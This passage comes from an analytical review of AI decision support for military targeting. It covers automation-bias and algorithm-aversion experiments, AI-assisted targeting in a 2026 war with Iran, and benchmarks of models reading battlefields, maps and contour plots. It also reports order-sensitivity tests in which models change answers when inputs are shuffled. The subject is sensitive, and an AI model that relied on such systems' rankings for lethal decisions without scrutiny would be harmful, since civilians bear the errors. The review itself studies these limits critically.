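| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23.0 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15.0 |
| Assistant, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Assistant, with justifications | 8 | 20.3 |

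The assistant scored 8 out of 10, which equalled only the lowest score among the four analysts, though Dantas and colleagues describe it in their summary as matching the human score. The analysts averaged 9.5. They took 26.5 minutes on average, while the assistant took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write a justification of two to four lines, which an analyst would need to check its work, it took longer than the analyst whose score it matched.

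Ten questions are too few to settle much. If a system gets 8 out of 10 right, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. The small sample also limits what can be concluded from the results of a small Llama model, which got 5 questions right when it had to justify its answers and 7 when it didn't. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification led the model to a wrong answer. That may be right, but they also used a lower temperature for the answers without justifications, which could also have affected the scores.

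The test covered knowledge of doctrine, not image interpretation or the ranking of entities. The analysts also wrote a report on a target image by hand, without the assistant, and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7. The assistant did not attempt the report. Dantas and colleagues next plan a comparison that uses the assistant for this task. So far, the pilot shows that a modest offline system can look things up quickly, which is useful. It does not show that the system helps an analyst do the job.

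### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, can cause deaths, and so can its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they would do better to accept. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

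In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust a robot's advice too much. They showed 135 people quick series of images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

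When the AI disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. Had they reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent, so they kept correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. They had little other information to rely on, since each image had appeared for well under a second and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task wasn't meant to model real military procedure. It does show how far people may defer when they are unsure, which probably also applies to military staff working with a blurred image and a deadline.

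Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among future officers. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

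Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the trials counted, against 9.0 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues put the rates at about 8 and 18 percent when they counted only trials where the advice was wrong and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap in switching remained after the statistical adjustment, but the two surveys were three years apart and the public gained a good deal of experience with AI in that time, so military training may not explain all of it.

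The paper's other main result is less well supported. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the analysis to cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the numbers don't seem to fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so almost no rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet could have been removed. If those rounds are still included, a cadet who was right at the start and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it would count as rejecting correct advice, and such cases could make up a large part of the 44 percent. Kahn and colleagues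 acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The experimenters also told participants whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in training. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the adviser described as tested, whether it was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if claims about testing are true. But the experimenters randomised the correctness of the advice separately from the description, so the cadets were giving extra weight to a description that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. An armed force that labels an adviser "tested" should expect its officers to rely on it more, whatever the test covered.

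The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), rebuilt the interface of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), also reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when expected harm to civilians was high, and no general automation bias. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice.

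Explanations may help less with a vision-language model, whose stated reasons may have played no part in its ranking. Battle managers in DASH 2 were also more confident when the software gave reasons. Greater acceptance helps only if the advice is good, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. To find out which effect is stronger, an experiment would need to give people persuasive reasons for bad rankings.

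### Labels on a screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian test of advice shown directly on an image, which is closer to how a vision system might mark up a map. Trainee officers played gunners protecting a patrol. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. The person held either a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone or a camera. Some clips had a correct label imitating AI software, some had a wrong label, and some had no label.

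In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they blurred and darkened the footage for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, and the labels still had no significant effect. With the clear footage, trainees did slightly worse when the label was wrong than when it was correct (75.9 against 78.6 percent). With the blurred footage, they did slightly better when the label was wrong (72.2 against 69.4 percent), which looks like noise.

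The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the labels had no effect. The first round had about 216 decisions for each type of label and the second about 108. Even if the decisions had been independent, which they weren't, samples of that size would leave a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way in the first round and 12 in the second. A label could therefore have changed one decision in ten without being detected, which would be a large effect in a real targeting cell.

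The trainees needed help with some clips. One series used an oddly shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94 percent when a man in uniform held a rifle and 32 percent when the same man held the camera. Yet the estimated effect of correct labels in that series was zero. Many trainees said they had stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. They also remained confident in their own decisions when those were wrong.

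Their distrust was reasonable, because correct and wrong labels were equally common in the design and a label was therefore no more informative than a coin toss. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80 percent reliable in future work. Holbrook's robot and the aircraft adviser at West Point were no more informative, but participants there received no feedback that could have shown them this.

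The advisers in these studies were right only about half the time, whereas a current model would be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a model give 40 sensible rankings will probably check the forty-first less carefully. An hour in a laboratory with a much less accurate adviser can't reproduce that, so the reassuring results from cadets and trainees may understate automation bias with a good adviser.

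*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues gave no benefit to alert people in an undersea threat-detection task. When people were tired, their detection held up with the cues, but they became more confident about their false alarms. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their attitudes are worth knowing, but officers who report caution in a survey may behave differently when tired.

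Participants in all these experiments chose between two answers and could plainly see the advice, so the experiments can't detect how a priority ranking can mislead people by keeping options out of sight. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias, where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, from what it calls a triage trap, where the system presents a single best target and the commander never sees the alternatives. The commentary reports no measurements, but its argument is consistent with DASH 2, where staff had 300 options per problem and so depended on the top of the list. If the screen shows five entries and the bridge is ranked ninth, an officer's scepticism makes little difference because the bridge isn't on the screen.

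### The war with Iran

In 2026 the United States used AI-assisted prioritisation in a major war. Little is publicly known about how it worked, and the available statements come from very different kinds of sources.

The official claims concern scale and speed. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, reports that the United States credits its AI decision-support systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. The Pentagon has also told Congress about AI tools meant to protect civilians, including an assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian surroundings by 97 percent. That figure comes from an Army exercise, not the war, and Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified it. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure accuracy.

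According to a March 2026 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, cited by Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command relied heavily on the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. The report doesn't reveal how long they then spent on the decision.

Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, go further and write that large language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, alongside older machine-vision systems. Their statement bears most directly on priority rankings, but it appears in a legal commentary that doesn't specify which model did what, what form its priorities took or how often people overruled it. The statement is credible, given how far the Pentagon had already gone in adopting commercial models, but it isn't an official finding.

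Shoker and Dorsey also report more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At 1,000 a day, the systems would have generated 38,000 targets in that time, nearly three times as many. The difference could mean that people rejected most of the suggestions, that the higher rate lasted only a few days, that many entries were duplicates or that the available aircraft limited the number of strikes. The public figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

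Review time is even harder to infer. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target would get 86 seconds of attention only if one person reviewed them all in sequence. A hundred reviewers working eight hours each would have 48 minutes per target. Neither Shoker and Dorsey nor Kahn and colleagues give the number of reviewers or a measured review time for American staff in this war. The concern that this pace could be too fast for careful checking is reasonable, but it is still an inference.

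How long Israeli soldiers had to validate targets in Gaza is disputed. Shoker and Dorsey repeat reports that some had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. They attribute the outcomes instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the choice of threshold mattered more than rushed approvals, and an experiment on automation bias would not capture its effect.

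Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. The total doesn't show how many of those deaths followed from an AI recommendation, or how many there would have been without AI. Supporters of these systems argue that better intelligence makes strikes more precise, but Shoker and Dorsey answer that the public evidence for fewer casualties is poor. The poor evidence also makes it hard to establish that AI caused additional deaths.

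AI was used widely in the campaign, so it may have been involved in the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, but neither that wide use nor later tests of how models respond to imagery of Minab establish that it was. Shoker and Dorsey, severe critics of AI-enabled targeting, don't mention the strike in their account of the war. To attribute the strike to AI, an investigator would need records showing whether a system had put the site on a target list, what data it used, where it ranked the site and what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

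## Benchmark tests of battlefield understanding

Benchmarks can test directly whether a model can read a map or an image of a battlefield, which the trials with staff don't show. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so researchers can give the same questions to a new model or a group of officers and compare the results. They can also sort the questions by skill. For the island exercise, they might ask which symbol is the convoy, whether it is north of the bridge, and whether the hospital road is likely to stay open. Benchmark scores are better for ruling out a model as an adviser than for showing that it is ready. A model that can't find the convoy has no sound basis for ranking it, but one that answers all three questions correctly may still rank the entities badly.

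Small reading errors also add up. If a ranking depends on five facts and a model reads each correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets all five right only 59 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

### Questions from wargame replays

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from a wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. One part has 424 multiple-choice questions about images of the game, covering terrain, units, positions, relative strength and the overall situation. Four models answered them, as did people from military academies and strategy-gaming communities. The table shows percentage scores for the people and two of the models.

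| Category | People | Doubao-v1 | GLM-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and surroundings | 72.1 | 57.9 | 23.3 |
| Identifying units | 81.9 | 59.3 | 27.8 |
| Positions of units relative to each other | 80.1 | 71.3 | 29.4 |
| Positions relative to key points | 80.9 | 69.2 | 15.0 |
| Comparing forces | 78.5 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| Situation analysis | 85.9 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| Overall | 79.9 | 58.2 | 27.0 |

Doubao-v1 had the best overall score of the four models and came fairly close to human scores on positions. The gap between people and models was widest in situation analysis, where people scored 85.9 percent and the best model, GLM-4V, scored 37.5 percent. Yin and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty combining several pieces of information into one assessment.

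That may be right, but the models' scores in this category are not very reliable. All four are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the category had only 24 questions. If so, GLM-4V answered nine correctly and Doubao-v1 seven, while guessing among four options would give about six. GLM-4V also identified only 27.8 percent of units correctly, so it is hard to believe that it understood the situation better than Doubao-v1 did. The gap between people and models is too large to be chance, but GLM-4V's lead in this category may well be luck. The overall score is a plain average of the six categories, so those 24 questions would determine a sixth of it.

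In another part of the benchmark, people and models proposed plans. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0, compared with 45.0 for average players, 80.7 for experts and 92.3 for elite players. Another AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, assigned the scores, based partly on factual correctness. If it misread the game, it could mark a correct description as wrong, so this comparison is less reliable than the multiple-choice one.

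All these models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published WGSR-Bench scores for their successors. Results on ordinary maps suggest the gap has narrowed. *OmniMapBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,096 questions about nine kinds of map, including transport maps, indoor plans and satellite images. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 31 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75 percent. Google has since released stronger models.

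Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88 percent on questions that only required finding something on the map, but 63 percent on those that took several steps of reasoning. Models also tended to do worse on topographic maps and satellite images than on tourist maps, although the first two are closest to what a military staff uses. About one question in six requires an ordering, and a single swapped pair makes the whole answer wrong, so a near miss gets the same score as a complete reversal. Kendall's tau would give them different scores.

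Chen and colleagues also measured how much a benchmark depends on its images. They had GPT-4.1 describe each picture without seeing the question, then answer the question from the description alone. Their index is the share of accuracy lost:

$$\text{VDI} = \frac{\text{accuracy with image} - \text{accuracy with description}}{\text{accuracy with image}}$$

With descriptions of up to 1,024 tokens, the loss was 2 percent on a set of science diagrams and 34 percent on the maps. So a model could score well on some image benchmarks without much ability to use images. The result also matters for how developers build advisers. The Brazilian assistant that Dantas and colleagues tested stores the diagrams in its manuals as written captions. That may work well for an antenna diagram, but converting maps to text before anyone has asked a question would probably lose facts needed for the ranking.

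### Written scenarios from real conflicts

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the military judgement of nine models using text alone. They turned 136 engagements fought since 1945 into written scenarios and removed the names of countries and places. Their sample prompt describes a besieged government force whose supply road passes an enemy-held office block, which shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. The prompt also gives the distances, the weather, the remaining ammunition and the condition of the troops. A vision-language adviser would have to find many of these facts in maps and pictures, so a WARBENCH score measures how well a model judges a situation once it has been given those facts.

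The models wrote plans, and three AI judges each marked every plan out of ten using a fixed rubric. A plan could earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues then rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the best model, a large open one and the weakest small one.

| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
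|---|---|---|---|
| Open country or desert | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Urban | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Forces within 2 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Forces more unequal than 3 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

All nine models scored lower in cities and in very unequal conflicts. Li and colleagues attribute the urban drop to civilians, protected buildings and blocked lines of sight, which give a model more to weigh at once. But they report no scores for human officers on the same scenarios, and officers would probably find cities harder too. In a very unequal fight, the weaker side may have no good plan. The lower scores therefore show that these scenarios are harder to score well on, but they don't show whether a military staff would handle them better than the models.

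The difference between large and small models is clearer. Averaged over all scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.17. Where the law of war applied, Claude's recommendations complied with it in 92 percent of cases and Llama's in 31 percent. Compressing the small models to run faster on a laptop made them even worse. Armed forces that have to run a model offline, like the Brazilian analysts, therefore shouldn't assume that results from a large model apply to the one they can use.

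Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the judges. If a judge favoured its own plans, close comparisons would be unreliable. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 0.79, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't a judge, averaged 0.77. GPT-5.4 Pro's marks for itself make up a third of its average, so if they were 0.06 too high, that would account for the whole gap. Self-preference couldn't plausibly explain the difference between 0.84 and 0.17. Li and colleagues compared the AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios and found 89 percent agreement on average when the judges used the experts' checklists, but this comparison covered legal violations, not the quality of the tactics.

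The total score is a poor measure of priority rankings. Only three of the rubric's ten points are for targets, so a plan with entirely wrong priorities could in principle still score 0.7.

Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40 percent of the sentences, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the tactical details with conflicting reports. Some of the second drop is unavoidable, because any reader would do worse with false reports in place of true ones. More worryingly, the models often picked one version of events and ignored the contradiction, which a good staff officer would have reported.

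### Scoring by who wins

Researchers can score a model without an answer key by checking whether it wins a game. Wang and colleagues built a simulation in which teams of five vehicles fight in a 30-by-16-metre arena, in full view of an overhead camera. A vision-language model describes the camera image, and a smaller language model turns the description into orders such as attack, support or retreat.

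The rule-based expert system that supplied the training labels scores the threat from each enemy vehicle by position, the importance of the zone and the local balance of forces. It also estimates the danger to each friendly vehicle, then applies eleven rules, such as attacking if only one enemy is left. The trained models learned to imitate these decisions, so comparing their priorities with the expert system's would only show how well they had copied it, including any badly chosen weights.

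The win rate is a more independent measure. The trained system won 83 percent of games against a rule-based opponent and 80 percent against one that had learned by trial and error. Without the expert labels, the same pair of models won 67 and 71 percent. The labels seem to have helped, but a rule-based team won 58 percent of its games against another rule-based team. Two equal teams should each win about half at most, so either one side had an advantage or the results are noisy by several percentage points. It is also unclear whether the rule-based opponent was the program that supplied the labels. If it was, the system had in effect been trained on its opponent's decisions, though that wouldn't explain its success against the other opponent.

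The system won these games even though it misread much of the scene. Against the rule-based opponent, its perception accuracy was 68 percent and it found 76 percent of what it should have. Misplacing one of five identical vehicles may have little effect in a small arena, but a similar mistake could matter much more on a map with a hospital, and the arena win rate would not reveal that risk.

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger game, *Beyond All Reason*, in which players gather resources, build units and fight against several opponents or alongside allies. Eight vision-language models received an overview map, close-up views and a written summary of the game. The game paused while they responded, so slow answers did not put them at a disadvantage. The table gives the share of games won against easy, medium and hard computer opponents by Gemini-3.7-Flash, the best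 model overall, and by people using the same interface.

| Match | Gemini-3.7-Flash (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100 / 43 / 30 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Two against two | 83 / 40 / 20 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Three against four | 17 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 80 |
| Four players, each alone | 20 / 7 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 70 |

The last row is the most relevant to priority rankings, because a player with three enemies has to decide which threat to deal with first. However, a player can also lose such a game because of a weak economy or slow construction. Kim and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

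The results depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. Gemini-3.7-Flash won every duel against the easy opponent with Kim and colleagues' software, which lets the model command groups of units and keep notes, but won 17 percent with software adapted from an earlier study. An evaluation of an adviser therefore has to cover the whole system that staff will use, because a score for the model alone may not carry over to that system.

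The ranking of the models also changed with the task. Grok-4.6 did slightly better than Gemini-3.7-Flash at meeting production targets, but it won 23 percent of games at the easiest level of a task about surviving waves of attackers, compared with Gemini's 77 percent. Removing the images lowered Gemini's win rate in medium duels from 43 percent (13 of 30 games) to 20 percent (6 of 30). Chance could just about explain this drop, but it suggests that Gemini was using the images as well as the written summary.

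### Fast progress with photographs and exams

On some visual tasks, models now outperform the best people. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test in which models had to work out where 6,000 outdoor and other social-media photos were taken, without location data or search tools. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, compared with the 151 km Anthropic cites for the top 0.01 percent of players of GeoGuessr, an online game about locating street scenes.

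The two tasks differ, since GeoGuessr players could get more information by looking around and moving within a scene, while social-media photos may show more landmarks. Still, the gap is large, and Anthropic's weaker Opus 5 had a median error of 181 km, so progress between models has been fast. Human superiority in a 2025 benchmark is therefore a poor guide to current models' visual abilities.

Locating photographs is a different skill from reading a battlefield, though, because it relies heavily on knowledge of real places, which is little help when a wargame is set on an invented island. A median error of 37 km is also far too large for placing a convoy on a brigade's map, and Anthropic leaves precise location in battlefield settings to future research.

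Models have improved at strategic discussion too. In early 2026, the US Army War College (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. Three faculty panels examined them, and no examiner failed any of the four. According to the college's summary, unscripted questions exposed differences between the models that fixed benchmarks had not. In an oral exam, unlike a fixed benchmark, an examiner can ask why a model ranked a bridge as the top priority and then change a fact. However, the exam tested strategic thinking in conversation, not the ability to interpret images.

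### Limits of a single score

Most benchmarks present each item in only one way, so their scores don't show whether a model's correct answers depend on the presentation. Suppose every item has four equivalent versions. Model A answers three-quarters of the items correctly in all four versions and always misses the rest. Model B answers every item correctly in three versions and wrongly in the fourth. If the benchmark uses one randomly chosen version of each item, both models score about 75 percent. But the flip rate, the share of items a model gets right in some versions and wrong in others, is zero for model A and 100 percent for model B.

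Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026), in *TerraArt*, found a dependence of this kind in some of the strongest current models. They drew contour plots with a marked point and printed values on two of the closed lines around it. The models had to decide whether the point was higher or lower than its surroundings. The label closest to the point belonged to the inner line in one version and to the outer line in the other. Every line kept its own value, so the correct answer was the same in both.

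| Model | Closest label on inner line | Closest label on outer line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so GPT-6 Luna's 21 percent means it was systematically following the wrong label. Two of the researchers got 107 of 108 answers right in a blind check on a range of items, which makes it unlikely that the plots were unclear. Unhelpful labels are also common on ordinary maps. When Kawakatsu and colleagues drew real Japanese terrain with a popular program's default settings, the nearest label belonged to a different line at 78 percent of the points they could check. Three of these four models would have appeared to read maps almost perfectly on a benchmark whose maps happened to have helpful labels. Changing the order of a typed list is a similar check for text.

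The answer key can also be wrong. A question about a contour plot has a definite answer, but the answer to which target matters most depends on the goal and on who set the reference ranking. WARBENCH gives full marks for identifying "all priority targets", which is valid only if the experts' priorities are right. In WGSR-Bench, people missed 28 percent of the terrain questions, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the questions were hard or some of the keyed answers were debatable. If the key is wrong on one item in ten, a model that is always right scores 90 percent, and a model that shares the key's mistakes can score higher.

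Models may also have seen the answers in training. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could continue from memory, but they could run their more sensitive statistical check only on open models, because it needs access to a model's internal probabilities. Part of the closed models' lead may therefore come from recognising famous battles, even without the names. Anthropic repeated its photo test with pictures newer than the models' training data and got similar results, which is good evidence that memorisation didn't explain the original results. For a wargame benchmark, the simplest protection is to write new scenarios and keep them private, though outsiders then can't check the answer key.

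Finally, benchmark scenes are simpler than the screens staff use. WGSR-Bench's images come from a game with known rules and standard symbols, and Wang and colleagues' camera shows the whole arena. Multiple-choice questions also point the model to what matters. An officer who asks for a ranking of four entities may have left out a fifth, such as a landslide on the hospital road visible only in one corner of the drone image. A model could answer every benchmark question about the bridge and the convoy correctly and still not mention the landslide.

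## Experiments that change the order, labels or accompanying text

The officer on the island typed the bridge first and the mast last. To test whether that order affects a model's ranking, you can ask the same question with the items listed in different orders and compare the answers. Researchers have run many such experiments with questions from school and medical exams, recipes, financial documents, factory inspections and people's taste in films, but none of their datasets is military.

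### Shuffling the same evidence

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) describes FACET-PROBE, a June 2026 audit of 18 multimodal models across 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials. Six of the models are commercial and twelve are free to download. The researchers gave every model the same six orderings of each item and counted an item as flipped if the answer changed at least once. When they shuffled the options in a multiple-choice question, they tracked the content of the chosen option because the same option could appear under a different letter.

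| What changed order | Average of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Images in a set | 24% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Text and images mixed together | 50% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| Average of the five | 35% | 13% | 17% | 19% |

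Even the most stable model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, flipped on 13.4 percent of items on average. Nearly every model flipped most often on mixed text and images, the format closest to the combination of map, drone frame and reports that a staff officer uses.

Some of these flips are probably harmless. For passages and documents, the researchers compared short written answers, so the same answer worded differently could count as a flip. For mixed material, the answers were often whole paragraphs, and an AI judge decided whether all six meant the same thing. On one set of short answers from the Gemini models, the judge's flip rate was 5 to 11 points higher than a direct count of switches between right and wrong answers. The direct count leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another, so the true rate may lie between the two.

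The researchers also had to discard 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset because the questions referred to an image by its position, such as "the second image", and shuffling the images would have changed their meaning. A military test would have the same problem with a report that mentions "the vehicle in the third photo".

### Subtracting chance

To estimate how many flips were due to chance, Paruchuri and colleagues ran a same-input control, in which they gave a model the original ordering six times. They then subtracted one flip rate from the other:

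$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = F_{\text{shuffled}} - F_{\text{same}}$$

On sets of medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 10 percent of items when the order changed and on 3 percent when the order stayed the same, so reordering accounts for 7 percentage points. For the smaller Gemini-Flash 3, the rates were 14 and 10 percent, so most of its changes may have been due to chance.

The published control covers only eight combinations of model and dataset, all with the two Gemini models at a temperature of zero. For Claude and ChatGPT, the researchers ran only a rougher check, making the same call three times. The three answers disagreed in 6 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29 percent for ChatGPT 5.5, so chance probably accounts for a good part of the flips in the ChatGPT column. Chance is unlikely to explain all the flips, because taking the majority of three calls for each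 ordering changed the flip rates of the six commercial models by no more than 4 percentage points.

The subtraction also understates the effect of order when answers are noisy. Suppose chance alone would flip 50 percent of items and order alone would flip 20 percent, independently. Together they flip $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 60$ percent. Subtracting the 50 percent leaves only 10 points for order, because half the items that order would flip also flip by chance. This seems to have happened at higher temperatures. The estimated order effect for multiple-choice options fell from about 5 points to about 2 in both Gemini models, but the noise-adjusted swing in Gemini-Pro's accuracy between orderings fell only from 13 points to 10.

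### Why more capable models flip less

Across the 18 models, the correlation between capability and flip rate was about −0.95, so more capable models almost always flipped less often. A plausible reason is that a better model gives the right answer a larger lead. Suppose a model scores the bridge 2.0 and the convoy 1.8, and whichever is listed first gains 0.3. The convoy then wins when it is listed first, but it would still lose if the bridge scored 4.0.

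However, part of the correlation follows from how Paruchuri and colleagues measured capability. They used correct answers from the same trials in which they measured flips, and an item can't flip unless at least one of its six answers is wrong. A model that is right 99 percent of the time can therefore flip on at most 6 percent of items. The researchers also acknowledge that models from the same family aren't independent evidence.

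The effect of order also depends on how difficult the choice is. When the researchers shuffled descriptions of software tools and the request clearly called for one of them, the two Gemini models changed their choice on none of 200 items. On a harder set of requests, they changed it on more than half. A model may therefore give the same answer in any order when comparing a collapsed bridge with a working radio mast, but change its answer on the close calls for which a staff would most want advice.

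Li, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, concluding in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that models which reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias. They put the correct answer to about 14,000 text-only exam questions in position A every time, then B, C and D, and compared the total scores. The smallest model's score varied by up to 57 points, and GPT-5.2's by 2 to 8 points depending on the prompt. But this measure can miss flips, because the total score stays the same if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The commercial models in FACET-PROBE also reasoned before answering, and their answers still flipped. GPT-5.2's largest gap was 21 points, in Chinese, so allied staffs have reason to test a model in the language they will use.

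None of the experiments in this section covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of spatial awareness, reports a strong position bias in GPT-6 Luna, although the model's accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with the options in their original order than with them shuffled. Judging by the trend, the strongest current models should flip less often than Gemini-Pro 3.1 did. They probably still flip sometimes, since Claude Fable 5.2 lost 24 points on Kawakatsu and colleagues' contour plots when only the position of the labels changed.

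### Confidence is a poor warning

An officer may not be able to tell from a model's stated confidence that its answer is unstable. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this with hard medical questions, giving seven models one passage of evidence at a time and asking for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each. They then compared each model's flip rate with its stated doubt. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.9, or 10 percent doubt, and a flip rate of 40 percent would have a gap of 30 points. The measured gaps ranged from 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

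These gaps may overstate the models' overconfidence, because confidence in one answer is different from stability across six orderings. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, always reports 90 percent confidence, and makes its errors independently in each of six runs. All six answers will be right only 53 percent of the time, so the model will flip on about 47 percent of items and show a gap of 37 points despite perfect calibration. The warning still matters in practice, because an officer who sees "90 percent confident" will probably assume that the answer would stay the same if the list were reordered.

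Written reasons may not help much either. An AI judge classified 126 flipped multiple-choice items and most often (58 percent) found that the model had justified its different answers with arguments about the content. This is weak evidence, because three AI judges agreed only modestly on such classifications and saw only short excerpts of the answers. But it fits the earlier worry that the explanation about the convoy's blood supplies would read equally well no matter what caused the model to rank the convoy second.

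### Prompts that worked once

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. The most promising prompt in FACET-PROBE told the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On medical text questions, it cut Gemini-Pro's flip rate from 30 to 18 percent but raised Gemini-Flash's from 26 to 30 percent. Neither model improved on visual maths problems. Adding a second round of checking to the rewriting raised Gemini-Pro's rate back to 29 percent. A warning about order made five models slightly worse on average.

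More reasoning helped only on hard questions. Raising Gemini-Pro's limit from about 1,000 reasoning tokens to 24,000 cut its flip rate on the medical text from 41 to 28 percent, but its rate on an easier exam stayed at about 11 percent. A fix for order effects on written reports may therefore not work on maps or with a newer model.

### Models that only choose

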